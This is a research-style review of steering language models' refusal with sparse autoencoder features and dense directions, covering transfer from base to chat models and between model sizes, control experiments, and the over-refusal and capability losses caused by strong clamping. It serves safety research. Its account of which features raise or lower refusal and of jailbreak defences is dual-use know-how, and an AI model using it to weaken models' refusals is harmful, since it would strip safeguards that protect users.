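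To test whether the failure comes from the prompt format or from the change in weights, researchers could rank features for each model on both the chat template and the plain format, making four rankings instead of two. If the base model's ranking on the chat template resembled the chat model's, the prompt format would explain most of the failure. If the two rankings still shared only a few features, instruction tuning would be the better explanation.

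The two sets of features may also have steered the model with different strengths. The length of rₖ is the length of r multiplied by the cosine between them, so if Galichin and colleagues added the vectors as the fit produced them, the base-picked vector was about a third shorter than the chat-picked one. They describe the chat-picked features as controlling refusal when 32 or more are used, and the cosine at 32 was 0.44. The base-picked features never reached that cosine, and stronger steering or more features might have had a greater effect. Galichin and colleagues don't report a test at matched strength.

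They also didn't steer the base model with the features picked on it, so it isn't clear that anything failed to transfer. The features may have steered the base model towards refusal and lost that effect after instruction tuning, or they may only have activated on harmful subjects and never produced refusal in either model. In the second case, the problem is ranking features by what activates them, which could also fail when the features are picked and used on the same model.

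The result covers one model, one layer and one behaviour, and other behaviours may work differently. Galichin and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which Ward and colleagues examined backtracking, where a model abandons one line of reasoning and tries another. Ward and colleagues found a direction for backtracking in base models that reasoning training later amplified. Selecting features on the base model may therefore work better when that model already uses the relevant features in the same situations.

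### When the dictionary is part of the problem

Even the chat-picked features recovered only about a quarter of the refusal direction's squared length, and no single feature came close to matching the direction. An earlier study suggests that the SAE's training text was part of the reason. In *SAEs are highly dataset dependent* (November 2024), Kissane, Krzyzanowski and Nanda trained two SAEs on the chat version of Qwen1.5 0.5B, a very small model, using the same layer, the same settings and 400 million tokens for each. The text for one came from the Pile, a large collection of web pages, books and other documents, and the text for the other came from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a million real conversations with chatbots.

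The researchers then ranked each SAE's features by the difference in average activation between harmful and harmless instructions, using 64 pairs, and fitted the top features to the refusal direction. It took more than 32 features from the web-text SAE to fit the direction better than a single feature from the chat-data SAE did.

This may be because the two SAEs learned different features. The top feature in the chat-data SAE activated on the template tokens at the end of harmful requests, just before the model would refuse. In the web-text SAE, the top feature usually activated at the end of the assistant's replies, and the next one on newlines, often in text about chemistry. The web-text feature closest to the refusal direction activated on words such as "bomb" and "terrorists" wherever they appeared. Kissane and colleagues suggest that web text often mentions harm but rarely contains harmful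 instructions, so an SAE with about 32,000 features would not learn a feature for them.

They then trained two more SAEs on the base model's activations, using the same two datasets and the same chat formatting. The SAE trained on the base model with chat data reconstructed the chat model's refusal direction better than the SAE trained on the chat model with web text. Its closest single feature was also nearer to that direction. This fits the view that the base model already represents refusal, and that an SAE can learn a feature for it if the training text contains enough examples.

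Tests in both studies that weakened refusal instead of inducing it favoured the same features.

Kissane and colleagues presented the work as an interim report, with one small model and one SAE for each dataset. They used standard SAEs rather than the Top-k SAEs in Galichin and colleagues' experiment. Still, their finding helps explain the modest cosine of 0.51, since Galichin and colleagues also trained their SAE on pretraining text.

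A base SAE trained on ordinary text can still contain most of the refusal direction. *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) tested Gemma Scope's base SAEs on a Gemma chat model and reports a cosine of 0.86 between the rebuilt refusal direction and the real one. Further training on LMSYS-Chat-1M raised it to 0.98. If the study followed Kissane and colleagues' method here, as it did for its other reconstruction tests, these figures use every active feature instead of the top 64, including those more active on harmless requests. That would make them hard to compare with 0.51, but together the results suggest that the dictionary spreads refusal over many features, each contributing a little.

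SAEs often divide one concept among several similar features, which researchers call feature splitting. This matters for any method that keeps only a short list of features. Liu, Wang and Zou (2026) found in *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* that features within such a group can steer about equally well yet have very different scores, so a top-k cut-off keeps some and drops others. Their method uses the similarity between features to recover the dropped ones, and it improved steering across several methods and tasks.

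Feature splitting may also explain part of why the overlap is only 5 in 64. The base and chat rankings may sometimes have picked different members of the same group, in which case counting only identical features makes the lists look more different than they are. Splitting can't be the whole explanation, because close substitutes should have rebuilt the refusal direction about equally well, and the two sets of features did not.

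### Base-trained SAEs that do steer chat models

Other studies have steered chat models with base-trained SAEs after choosing the features on the chat model. Assogba and colleagues defended four chat models against jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's refusals). They used base-trained SAEs for two of them, from Gemma Scope for Gemma 2 2B and from Llama Scope for Llama 3.1 8B. For Gemma 2 9B and Qwen2.5 7B, they used SAEs trained on the chat versions.

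Assogba and colleagues chose features by comparing the chat model's activations on a harmful request with and without a jailbreak. On all four models, steering with those features improved safety more than the closest dense method for the same loss of other abilities. The advantage was largest on Llama 3.1 8B, whose SAE was trained on the base model. The four models differ in too many ways to show whether a chat-trained SAE would have helped more, but the base-trained ones were good enough to use.

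Two of their choices probably made this easier. They took activations from the words of the request instead of the template tokens, and they did not steer special tokens, because these were unlike the SAEs' training text. They also found that good results often needed tens or hundreds of features, and they suggest that some earlier attempts at SAE steering did badly because those attempts used only a handful. Galichin and colleagues' experiment also needed at least 32 features, even when the features were well chosen.

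In *Look Before You Steer*, Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026) found that single features were enough for an easier task. They steered the chat versions of Gemma 2 2B and 9B with Gemma Scope SAEs. The paper doesn't specify whether the SAEs were trained on the base or chat models, but Gemma Scope has none trained on the 2B chat model, so the 2B SAEs must have been trained on the base model.

They first kept the 300 features that activated much more often on safety-related prompts than on neutral text. They then clamped each feature, measured how much the model's output probabilities changed, and discarded features with too small an effect. This second step addresses the weakness in the base ranking because it tests what a feature does as well as what activates it.

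For each remaining feature, Khan and colleagues looked for the smallest steering strength that raised the refusal rate by 10 percentage points on 100 safety-related prompts. At layer 20 of the 2B model, they found such a strength for 88 of 100 features. They found one for 89 of 100 with a larger SAE at the same layer, and for 73 at layer 22.

These numbers look much better than Galichin and colleagues' results, but a rise of 10 points on prompts that the model may already be inclined to refuse is an easier threshold to reach than refusal of half of all harmless prompts. The experiment also had no control with randomly chosen features. On Llama 3.1 8B, all 300 features that Khan and colleagues tested reached the threshold, so the test may partly measure how the model reacts to any strong steering. However, their keyword classifier detected only 57.5% of the refusals that an independent judge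 found, so some features may have worked better than reported.

Neither study took features selected on the base model and tested them on the same chat models. Their results therefore support reusing the dictionary, but don't contradict Galichin and colleagues' negative result about reusing the selected features.

### What "transfer" means in REINS

In *REINS*, Ding, Xu and colleagues (August 2026) trained SAEs on two base models, Qwen3.5-4B-Base and Qwen3.5-2B-Base, and steered those same models. Their "transfer runs" kept the model and its SAEs fixed and changed the harmful prompts, so they did not test moving features from a base model to a chat model.

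The method, also called REINS, switches off features that support the harmful answer the model has started to write and briefly raises a fixed set of refusal features. Ding and colleagues tuned it on GUISE, their own collection of harmful requests hidden inside plausible tasks. On the 4B model, it raised the share of coherent refusals on GUISE from 3.7% to 63.7%.

They then tested the 4B model on three other prompt collections with the same steering settings. Before steering, it gave harmful replies to 49.1% of the prompts from AdvBench, 53.3% from JailbreakBench and 57.0% from HarmBench. With REINS, harmful replies fell below 7% on all three and refusals rose above 70%, while at most 5.6% of replies were empty, repetitive or otherwise unusable. The refusal features stayed the same across the collections, but the method chose which features to switch off separately for each prompt. So a selection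 of refusal features can carry over to new prompts on the same model.

Ding and colleagues tested one chat model, Gemma 3 1B, with a new set of refusal features chosen for it. Coherent refusals on GUISE rose from 3.0% to 21.3%, a much smaller gain than on the Qwen models, and unusable replies rose from 0.3% to 8.0%. They don't identify the SAE used in this test, so the result isn't evidence for or against SAEs trained on base models.

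The selection on Gemma 2 2B failed, but REINS shows that features picked on a base model can make that base model refuse. Ding and colleagues gave the model 16 instructions, each paired with a written refusal, and averaged each feature's activation over the words of the refusal, rather than recording activations at the end of harmful requests. They then subtracted the feature's activation on ordinary answers or on the model's own harmful answers, whichever was higher. A feature that merely responds to harmful subjects would also be active in the harmful answers, so it would score poorly. This method found only two refusal features for the 4B model.

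Their SAEs may also have contained better features. About 50 million of the 350 million training tokens for each SAE came from two safety datasets, BeaverTails and PKU-SafeRLHF, which fits Kissane and colleagues' advice to train on text from the relevant domain.

The obvious next experiment is to raise those two features in the chat version of Qwen3.5-4B. If that works, it would suggest that features picked on the base model can transfer when researchers choose them from refusals instead of requests. Ding and colleagues list instruction-tuned models among the cases still to be tested.

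### Checking a selection before relying on it

Reusing a base model's SAE avoids training a new one, but reusing the features selected on the base model saves very little work, because anyone who can steer a chat model can also run a few hundred prompts through it and rank the features there. It therefore makes sense, by default, to select features on the chat model and treat the base model's list as candidates. The following procedure tests both lists, assuming the SAE already reproduces its published scores on the base model.

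1. **Sort the prompts by what the chat model does.** Run harmful and harmless requests through the unsteered chat model, in its own chat template, and record whether it refuses. Joad and colleagues compare how often each feature is active on harmful prompts that the model refused and on harmless prompts that it answered. They record activations at the single position where the model is about to begin its reply. It also helps to compare the refused harmful prompts with any harmful prompts that the model answered, since a feature that only tracks the subject should look similar in both groups. Set aside some prompts of each kind for the steering test.

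2. **Rank the features on both models.** Use the same template and the same token position in each, so that a difference in format can't pass for an effect of instruction tuning. Count the features that appear on both lists. For each of the others, find the most similar decoder vector on the other list, because feature splitting can hide a match.

3. **Fit each list to the chat model's refusal direction.** A low cosine warns that the list leaves out most of what separates harmful from harmless requests in the chat model. In Gemma 2 2B, 0.44 was enough to affect refusal and 0.34 was not, but one model can't supply a general threshold. Use the cosine to decide which list to test first.

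4. **Steer the chat model with each list at the same strength.** Scale the combined vectors to the same length before adding them. Run the refusal direction itself at that length as a positive control, and the same number of randomly chosen features as a negative one. If the base-picked list fails, try it on the base model too, to learn whether it ever produced refusal.

5. **Read the replies.** Ding and colleagues sort them into harmful answers, coherent refusals, other safe answers and collapsed text. A simple count of harmful replies would treat collapse as a success. When they adapted a rival method called CorrSteer to their base model, harmful replies on AdvBench fell to zero only because every reply had collapsed.

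The number of held-out prompts also matters. In Ding and colleagues' JailbreakBench test, switching off randomly chosen features raised harmful replies from 53.3% to 73.3%. These percentages fit a test set of 30 prompts, so the increase is only six replies. A hundred prompts of each kind would be a reasonable minimum for telling a real effect from noise of that size.

The pattern of results then points to what needs fixing:

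| Result on the chat model | Likely cause | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| The refusal direction has no effect | Wrong layer, too little strength or a coding error | Fix the setup before judging any features |
| The refusal direction works but both lists fail | The SAE lacks refusal features or spreads them thinly | Try a longer list, then an SAE trained on chat conversations |
| The chat-picked list works and the base-picked list fails | The base ranking chose the wrong features | Keep the SAE and use the chat-picked list |
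| Both lists work | The base selection carries over | Use whichever list causes less over-refusal |
| Random features work about as well | The push is too strong or the refusal test is too loose | Lower the strength and check the replies by hand |

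## Carrying a feature to a different model

A chat model starts from its base model's weights, so an engineer can add a decoder vector from one to the other's activations unchanged. The failure on Gemma 2 2B came from choosing the wrong features. Separately trained models don't share a starting point, so an engineer has to map a feature's direction into the other model's activation space before using it there. Researchers have done this successfully for several behaviours, but almost always with dense directions, and there is much less evidence that it works for SAE features.

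### Why a direction can't be copied

Two models' residual streams can differ in width (2,304 entries in Gemma 2 2B and 3,584 in the 9B), and even when the widths match, the coordinates depend largely on chance during training. Rotating every vector in a model's residual stream and adjusting the weights to match would leave the model's outputs unchanged but give every decoder vector different entries. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (Bosco and Srinivasan, 2026) cites a 2025 study in which directions copied between models without translation did not transfer.

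### Fitting a map

The usual remedy is to learn the translation from examples. An engineer runs the same texts through model A, which has the feature, and model B, which needs it. Each token gives a pair of activations, x_A from a chosen layer of A and x_B from a chosen layer of B. The two models should split text into the same tokens, so most studies stay within one model family. The engineer then finds the matrix T and the constant vector u that minimise the average squared error in

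x_B ≈ Tx_A + u

A map of this form, a matrix plus a constant, is called affine. To move a decoder vector d, the engineer multiplies it by T and leaves out u. The reason is that steering adds a difference between two activations, and the constant is the same in both. If steering in A moves x to x + αd, the corresponding move in B is

[T(x + αd) + u] − [Tx + u] = αTd

As a two-dimensional example, suppose the fitted map sends (p, q) to (−2q, 2p + q) and then adds u = (5, −3). The decoder vector is d = (0.6, 0.8) and the strength is 10.

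| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Original activation | (2, 1) | (3, 2) |
| Steered activation | (8, 9) | (−13, 22) |
| Change | (6, 8) | (−16, 20) |

The change in B is 10Td, where Td = (−1.6, 2.0). Copying d into B unchanged would give a vector whose cosine with Td is only 0.25. Adding the constant to Td would be worse, giving (3.4, −1.0), which has a cosine of −0.82 with Td and so points in roughly the opposite direction. *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis* (Bello, Das and colleagues, 2025) does include the constant in its formula for mapped steering vectors. How much this matters depends on the size of the constant relative to the vector.

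The mapped vector in the example is also 2.56 times as long as d, so the strength that worked in A would add a longer vector in B. Researchers usually rescale the mapped vector to length 1 and choose the strength again on the new model.

Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025) estimate in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* that fitting the map between two small models takes about 1% of the computation needed to train an SAE, if the activations are already on disk. Choosing which layers to map between takes more thought. Chen and colleagues picked the layer of the larger model whose activations correlated best with the smaller model's, which paired layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B with layer 33 of the 9B. Bello and colleagues used layer 20 in both, which is about three-quarters of the way through the 2B but halfway through the 9B.

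### Do the two models have matching features?

A map can help only if both models represent the concept. In *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024) compared the features of SAEs trained on different models, but did not test steering. They ran the same web text through both models and paired each feature in one SAE with the feature in the other whose activations correlated most strongly with its own. They then discarded pairs that responded mainly to punctuation and other filler, pairs with no top token in common, and cases where several features matched the same partner. Typically, about 20% of the pairs remained.

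Lan and colleagues used two scores to compare the decoder vectors of the surviving pairs. SVCCA, a form of canonical correlation analysis, finds the linear transformations that best line up the two sets of vectors and averages the resulting correlations. RSA, or representational similarity analysis, tests whether features that are far apart in one model are also far apart in the other, without applying a transformation.

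For layer 11 of Gemma 2 2B and layer 21 of Gemma 2 9B, the SVCCA score was 0.70, compared with 0.009 for randomly paired features. The RSA score was 0.195, compared with 0.0004. The SVCCA score suggests that the two sets of features share structure that a linear map could use. The RSA score suggests that a rotation alone wouldn't be enough, since a rotation keeps all distances the same.

These scores describe only the best-matched features. The comparison also used just 22,500 tokens of web text, in which a feature for refusing harmful requests would rarely be active, so it gives little idea of whether refusal features have counterparts.

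### Moving a whole autoencoder

Chen and colleagues moved entire SAEs from smaller models to larger ones. They fitted two maps, one up to the larger model and one back down, and trained them so that each roughly undid the other. The transferred SAE takes an activation from the larger model, maps it down, encodes and decodes it with the original SAE, and maps the reconstruction back up. Every step except σ is affine, so the whole chain collapses into an ordinary SAE for the larger model:

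E′ = ES  a′ = Es + a

D′ = TD  b′ = Tb + u

Here S and s are the matrix and constant of the downward map. Column i of D′ is Tdᵢ, the same mapped decoder vector as before. Adding the encoder is useful because a true clamp requires the feature's current activation zᵢ, which the encoder can now calculate from the larger model's activations. The encoder requires the constants, which cancel when only a direction is moved.

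The results were usable but poor. An SAE that left 21% of the variance unexplained in Gemma 2 2B left 42% unexplained after the move to the 9B, and splicing in its reconstruction raised the prediction loss by 0.85 instead of 0.50. This is partly because the transferred decoder vectors can span at most 2,304 of the 9B's 3,584 dimensions, so the SAE can't reconstruct anything that the larger model represents only in the other 1,280.

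A transferred SAE can serve as a starting point for training. On two small Pythia models, Chen and colleagues used this approach to reach around 90% explained variance with 30 to 50% less computation than training from scratch, even after counting the computation for the maps. For someone whose model has no SAE, this may be a better use of the method than steering with the untrained transfer.

Chen and colleagues estimated which transferred features kept their role, but didn't steer with them. For each feature, they multiplied its activation by its direct effect on the score of the next token, and correlated the result across the two models. In GPT-2, features for grammatical structure transferred fairly consistently. Features for meaning split into a group that transferred well and a group that didn't. A refusal feature is probably a feature for meaning, so an engineer would have to test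 it individually.

### Steering with features from another model's SAE

In a small steering test, Bello and colleagues chose SAE features of Gemma 2 2B for three behaviours (writing in capitals, mentioning dogs and writing in French) and used them to steer Gemma 2 9B.

Bello and colleagues trained a map from the 2B's sparse code z directly to the 9B's activations, instead of mapping decoder vectors. Column i of this map is a direction in the 9B that corresponds to feature i of the 2B, so the map is effectively a new decoder for applying the 2B's features to the 9B. They found this more effective than using the activation-to-activation map, and they suggest that it loses less information.

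This is encouraging, but all three behaviours are easy to produce and easy to see in the output. Refusal is more conditional because the model has to identify which requests call for it. No study in this section transferred an SAE refusal feature to another model and measured whether that model refused more.

### Dense directions: languages, opinions and answer choices

Chen and colleagues' clearest steering results come from dense vectors for languages. For each of 20 European languages, they subtracted the average activation on English text from the average on the same text translated into that language. They then steered the model while it answered 163 English prompts and recorded how often it replied in the intended language, which it almost never did without steering.

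| Language | 9B, own vector | 9B, vector from 2B | 2B, own vector | 2B, vector from 9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 85% | 83% | 81% | 79% |
| Spanish | 80% | 69% | 74% | 69% |
| Swedish | 79% | 31% | 69% | 48% |
| Greek | 87% | 4% | 85% | 48% |
| Czech | 55% | 0% | 42% | 2% |
| French | 9% | 69% | 83% | 77% |
| Italian | 7% | 56% | 69% | 60% |

The outcomes were close to all or nothing, which an average over all the languages would hide. Of the 20 vectors moved up to the 9B model, six produced the right language more than half the time and twelve did so 4% of the time or less.

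Languages that appear more often in web text transferred better, probably because Chen and colleagues fitted the map to web text, and a least-squares fit is most accurate on whatever is common in its data. Refusals are also rare in web text, so a map fitted this way might fail to preserve a refusal direction, much as theirs failed to preserve the Czech one.

A second experiment points to the same weakness. Chen and colleagues fitted a map between the chat versions of the two models and used it to transfer dense vectors for following formatting instructions. Transfers from the 2B to the 9B were generally weak, even where the 9B's own vector worked well. They suspect the chat template is the cause, because they took these vectors from the last token of the prompt, where the activation reflects the template's special tokens, but fitted the map on text without such tokens. Researchers usually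 take the refusal direction from the same position, so the text used to fit a map for refusal should probably include chat-formatted examples.

Bello and colleagues fitted their maps for chat models on a mix of one-third chatbot conversations and two-thirds general text. Their largest test of dense vectors used 13 multiple-choice tasks about a model's stated attitudes, such as whether it accepts being modified. For each question, they measured how strongly the 9B model preferred one answer over the other, both with its own steering vector and with one moved from the 2B model. The average correlation between the two sets of preferences ranged from 0.73 to 0.98 across the tasks.

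Those correlations are weaker evidence of transfer than they look, because both sets come from the same model answering the same questions, and some questions lean heavily towards one answer whatever the steering. If the 9B's own vector raised every preference by exactly 2 points and the transferred vector did nothing, the correlation would still be 1. A large enough uniform shift would show up in the squared differences between the two sets. Bello and colleagues report that these are small, but don't show how a random vector would have scored.

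Lee, Weber and colleagues (2025), in *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings*, fitted a map between two models without running text through either. A language model scores each possible next token by comparing that token's unembedding vector with the final residual stream. Lee and colleagues took the unembedding vectors of 100,000 tokens in both models and found the matrix that best converted one set into the other. They reasoned that a direction that promotes certain tokens in one model should promote the same tokens in the other after conversion. They expected this to hold even for directions from earlier layers, because each layer adds to the residual stream rather than overwriting it.

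They used this to move dense vectors for seven behaviours, including refusal, from the 1B and 3B versions of Llama 3 to the 8B. In most cases, changing the steering strength affected the 8B's answers much as it did with the 8B's own vectors. Refusal here meant choosing one of two written answers, measured by the probability of that answer's letter. In one example, the question was whether there is a God, and the refusing answer was that the model has no personal beliefs. This result doesn't show that the 8B would turn down a harmful request in its own words.

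Bello and colleagues describe a concurrent study by Oozeer and colleagues that had less success with affine maps. *Activation Space Interventions Can Be Transferred Between Large Language Models* (2025) transferred steering vectors for safety-related behaviours, mainly with a nonlinear map, and reported mixed or negative results for affine ones. It also trained the map on the same data that supplied the steering vectors, so the map was directly exposed to the behaviour it was meant to transfer.

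### A safety direction in tool-calling models

*PRISM* (Bonás, Almeida and colleagues, 2026) reports the most demanding test of a transferred safety direction. It studies models that can call external tools, for example to filter job applicants or change records. Such a model can decline a request in words and still make the harmful call, so *PRISM* judges only the proposed calls.

They worked with dense directions. In a small model, they recorded the activation at the end of each prompt and sampled four responses to it. They then built a direction from prompts with few unsafe responses towards prompts with many. To carry it to a larger model, they compressed each model's activations to 256 dimensions and fitted a map on 1,024 prompts, all of them harmless. They chose the layer and the strength separately for each large model, then subtracted the mapped direction to make unsafe calls less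 likely.

| | Ministral 3, 8B to 14B | Llama 3.1, 8B to 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Responses with an unsafe call, unsteered | 18.6% | 48.4% |
| Responses with an unsafe call, steered | 10.9% | 13.0% |
| Change in accuracy on legitimate tool tasks (percentage points) | −0.8 | 0.0 |

For a third pair, from Qwen3.5-9B to 27B, they selected no steering in this direction because the unsteered model made no eligible calls on the prompts used to set the strength. Random directions of the same strength changed the rate of unsafe calls by at most 1.6 percentage points in any of the large models.

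The reduction in percentage points depends on the judge, but the proportional reduction is similar. Bonás and colleagues asked two more language models to assess the Llama 70B's calls, and the two disagreed on 59% of them. Claude Sonnet 4.6 counted 429 unsafe responses out of 800 before steering and 120 after, while Grok 4.5 counted 146 and 47. These are reductions of 39 and 12 percentage points, or 72% and 68% of the original counts, close to the 73% found by the main judge. The 800 responses come from only 40 scenarios, many of them closely related, so the uncertainty is larger than the count suggests.

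It's less clear what the direction represents. Bonás and colleagues built a second direction in each small model using a cruder label, whether the response contained any tool call, harmful or not. Its cosine with the original was above 0.99 in every case, so on these harmful prompts "make an unsafe call" and "make a call" are practically the same direction. The steady accuracy on legitimate tasks suggests that steering didn't simply make the large models use tools less. But mapping a direction accurately into another model doesn't show that it represents only unsafe calls.

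### Similar geometry is weak evidence

Measuring how well two models' activations or features line up is much easier than testing behaviour, and several papers treat a good score as evidence that steering will transfer. The scores are unreliable because steering can fail to transfer despite a good score, or transfer despite a poor one.

Some reported relationships between different models' features are hard to distinguish from chance. Bello and colleagues fitted a linear map from the decoder vectors of a Gemma 2 9B SAE to those of a 2B SAE, and took the resulting error of about 114 as strong evidence that the two sets were linearly related. Each SAE has 16,384 features. If every decoder vector has length 1, as is usual, the squared lengths in each set add up to 16,384, so an error of 114 leaves 114²/16,384, or 79%, of that total unexplained.

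Two unrelated SAEs would give about as good a fit. The fit pairs features by number, feature 1 with feature 1 and so on, although the numbering in each SAE is arbitrary. With 3,584 unrelated predictors and 16,384 rows, a regression explains about 22% of the total by chance (3,584/16,384) and leaves 78% unexplained. Bello and colleagues did get a much larger error when they repeated the fit with random matrices, but random entries on a larger scale would be enough to cause that.

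Low similarity can be just as misleading. Lee and colleagues found that token embeddings had similar arrangements across the sizes of Llama 3 and GPT-2, but not of Gemma 2, and they tried steering only on the first two families. Chen and colleagues and Bello and colleagues nevertheless achieved transfers on Gemma 2 with maps fitted to activations.

A more accurate map between models does not necessarily make steering more effective. On harmless prompts held back from fitting, Bonás and colleagues' map for Ministral had a normalised squared error of 0.25, and their map for Llama had an error of 0.60. The compression step also kept less of the Llama direction, 42% of its squared length against 59% for Ministral. Yet steering cut unsafe calls by about 73% in the Llama 70B and 41% in the larger Ministral. The two models differ in other ways, including how often they made unsafe calls before steering,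 but the less accurate map still preserved enough of the direction for steering to work.

Matching features by when they activate has a similar problem: two features may respond to the same words while their decoder vectors relate quite differently to the other features around them. Lan and colleagues note that a set of feature pairs can have a fairly high average activation correlation, such as 0.6, and an SVCCA score as low as 0.03.

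A fitted map can create the similarity it seems to reveal. Bosco and Srinivasan point out that a flexible map could synthesise the target model's own refusal direction. They moved dense refusal directions between transformers and models with other designs, using maps fitted on harmful and harmless prompts. The difference between harmful and harmless is one of the largest sources of variation in such data. Their maps were fitted with a penalty on large weights, which makes a map reproduce large variations like this one and shrink small ones.

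Suppose the first axis in both models is the refusal axis, which separates harmful from harmless requests, and the map leaves it unchanged but multiplies the second axis by 0.1. A source direction of (0.3, 0.95) has a cosine of only 0.3 with the refusal axis. The map turns it into (0.3, 0.095), which has a cosine of 0.95. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, a random direction typically has a cosine of about 0.016 with any given direction, but after a map that effectively keeps only 16 dimensions, this would rise to about 0.25. A high cosine between a mapped feature and the target's refusal direction may therefore be due more to the map than to the feature.

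A map fitted on general text may be inaccurate for refusal, as the language results suggest, but one fitted on harmful requests may push everything towards refusal. Bonás and colleagues made a reasonable compromise by using harmless prompts that resembled the task and included tools and a chat template.

### Controls for a transfer claim

Random directions are as useful a control here as in choosing features, but they have to go through the same map as the feature being transferred. For an SAE feature, unrelated features from the same SAE are a stricter control because the model uses those directions. If the unrelated features also make the target model refuse, its refusal is not evidence about the chosen feature.

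In their version of this control, Bosco and Srinivasan removed the part of each mapped random direction that lay along the target model's refusal direction. This tests whether any steering vector of the same size would have the same effect. But it also removes any refusal component the map may have added, so it can't measure how much the map adds. The control is worth running both with and without this step.

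To test whether the map has learned a real correspondence, the engineer refits it on shuffled pairs, matching each prompt's activation in A with a different prompt's activation in B. Bosco and Srinivasan ran this test when they moved a probe from Llama 3.1 8B to Falcon-Mamba. The probe was a simple classifier trained to recognise harmful prompts from Llama's activations. With the correct pairs, it always scored a harmful prompt above a harmless one. Shuffling the pairs reduced this to 33% of the time, below the 50% expected from guessing.

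They also restricted the map for this test to a rotation, which preserves every angle and so can't bend an unrelated direction towards refusal. The moved probe still worked on kinds of harm left out of training. On the hardest category, it ranked prompts correctly 75% of the time, compared with 78% for Falcon-Mamba's own probe. An engineer who suspects that a flexible map is creating the result can try the same restriction, though a rotation may miss real differences in how the two models scale their features.

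A probe that transfers shows that the target model represents harm in a similar way, but not that adding the direction will change its behavior. In Falcon-Mamba, Bosco and Srinivasan could read harm almost perfectly from one internal quantity, yet holding that quantity constant left refusal unchanged. Only the model's written replies can show whether steering works. The multiple-choice tests by Lee and colleagues and Bello and colleagues are not enough, because a vector can change which letter the model prefers without changing how it writes.

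The target model's own direction shows how much effect is possible, provided that it works. In Chen and colleagues' French test, the 9B model's own vector succeeded 9% of the time and the transferred one 69%. The 9B vector evidently did represent French, since it reached 77% when they moved it to the 2B model, so its low score in the 9B more likely came from the strength or layer used there. The result therefore doesn't show that transfer improves on the original. Both directions need the same search over strengths before anyone compares them.

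Fitting a map requires access to the target's activations, and anyone with that access can usually compute a dense refusal direction there in a few minutes, so it isn't obvious why anyone would transfer one instead. Bonás and colleagues found that transferred directions were not consistently better than ones estimated in the larger model. Transfer is more useful when labelled examples from the target are scarce. Given the same few labels, and allowed to flag 5% of harmless prompts by mistake, Bosco and Srinivasan's transferred direction detected 74% of harmful prompts from an unfamiliar category, compared with 63% for a direction fitted from scratch.

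The other good reason to transfer a feature is to steer a model that has no SAE. The chat versions of Gemma 2 2B and 9B would be convenient for testing this, because *Gemma Scope* includes SAEs trained on the 9B chat model. Researchers could pick refusal features on the 2B chat model, map them to the 9B chat model, and compare them there with random features, the 9B model's own refusal features and its dense refusal direction.

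## Setting the strength: what stronger refusal costs

An engineer who has a feature that makes a model refuse still has to choose how strongly to steer with it. In the best-documented experiments, moderate steering produced most of the extra refusals, while stronger steering added only a few more and made the model lose much of its knowledge and arithmetic ability. The strength at which this tradeoff worsens depends on the model, the feature and the kind of attack the engineer wants to stop.

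### How O'Brien and colleagues picked a feature and a clamp

The fullest measurements come from O'Brien and colleagues, who steered Phi-3 Mini, a small chat model that Microsoft had already trained extensively to refuse harmful requests. They trained Top-k SAEs on every sixth layer and used the one for layer 6, which had by far the lowest training loss. It has 24,576 features, 32 of them active at a time. They trained it on the chat model's own activations, in the model's chat format, with conversations and jailbreak prompts mixed into the web text, so a mismatch between base and chat models can't explain the damage they found.

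To find candidates, they asked the model for a manual on making a Molotov cocktail and listed the 52 features that were active on at least two tokens of its refusal. They then clamped each feature to 12 in turn and ran the model on 250 prompts sampled from WildGuard. They used 12 because, in preliminary trials, the model's replies mostly didn't start to change until the value exceeded 10.

Most of the candidate features, 39 of 52, made the model refuse fewer unsafe prompts than it did without steering. Feature 22373 had the largest effect, raising refusals of unsafe prompts from 58% to 97%, but it also raised refusals of safe prompts from 6% to 65%. With feature 20528, the model refused 84% of unsafe prompts and only 18% of safe ones.

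O'Brien and colleagues ran their main experiments on feature 22373, the most forceful feature they found but not the most selective. They clamped it at 10, which they considered the best balance, and at 12, for uses where safety matters most.

### What clamps of 10 and 12 did

O'Brien and colleagues compared feature steering with two simpler methods. One was a system prompt with instructions to be responsible, avoid harmful content and refuse repeated attempts to get around the safety instructions. The other, attention steering, used the same prompt but increased the weight it received in 64 of the model's attention heads, the components that move information between tokens.

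| | No steering | System prompt | Attention steering | Feature at 10 | Feature at 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe prompts refused, WildGuard | 58.33% | 69.50% | 91.60% | 90.65% | 96.02% |
| Unsafe prompts refused, XSTest | 90.50% | 96.50% | 98.50% | 92.00% | 94.00% |
| Safe prompts refused, WildGuard | 6.03% | 18.10% | 56.40% | 40.63% | 68.36% |
| Safe prompts refused, XSTest | 21.60% | 55.20% | 71.50% | 36.40% | 45.60% |
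| MMLU | 68.80% | 68.00% | 56.30% | 58.62% | 35.98% |
| TruthfulQA | 65.00% | 67.20% | 63.80% | 60.11% | 53.82% |
| GSM8K | 82.50% | 83.50% | 69.10% | 69.98% | 35.56% |

The system prompt left the capability scores almost unchanged but increased refusals of WildGuard's unsafe prompts much less. It also made the model refuse more than half of XSTest's safe questions. Attention steering and a clamp of 10 had similar effects on WildGuard's unsafe prompts, MMLU and GSM8K, though the clamp caused fewer refusals of safe prompts. The unsteered model already refused nine in ten of XSTest's unsafe questions, so they are a poor test of any of the methods.

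Much of the improvement on WildGuard came from refusing more of both the safe and unsafe prompts. The unsteered model's refusal rate was 52 percentage points higher on unsafe prompts than on safe ones. With feature 22373 clamped to 10, the gap was 50 points, and at 12 it was 28. Clamping feature 20528 to 12 widened the gap to 60 points, with the model refusing 79.10% of unsafe prompts and 19.47% of safe ones. But the model's score on MMLU, a test of knowledge, still fell to 57.51%, about as low as with feature 22373 at 10.

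### The exchange rate between refusals and ability

Going from 10 to 12 was a much worse bargain than going from no steering to 10.

| Change, in percentage points | No steering to 10 | 10 to 12 |
|---|---|---|
| More unsafe WildGuard prompts refused | 32.3 | 5.4 |
| More safe WildGuard prompts refused | 34.6 | 27.7 |
| MMLU lost | 10.2 | 22.6 |
| GSM8K lost | 12.5 | 34.4 |
| MMLU lost per extra point of unsafe refusals | 0.3 | 4.2 |
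| GSM8K lost per extra point of unsafe refusals | 0.4 | 6.4 |

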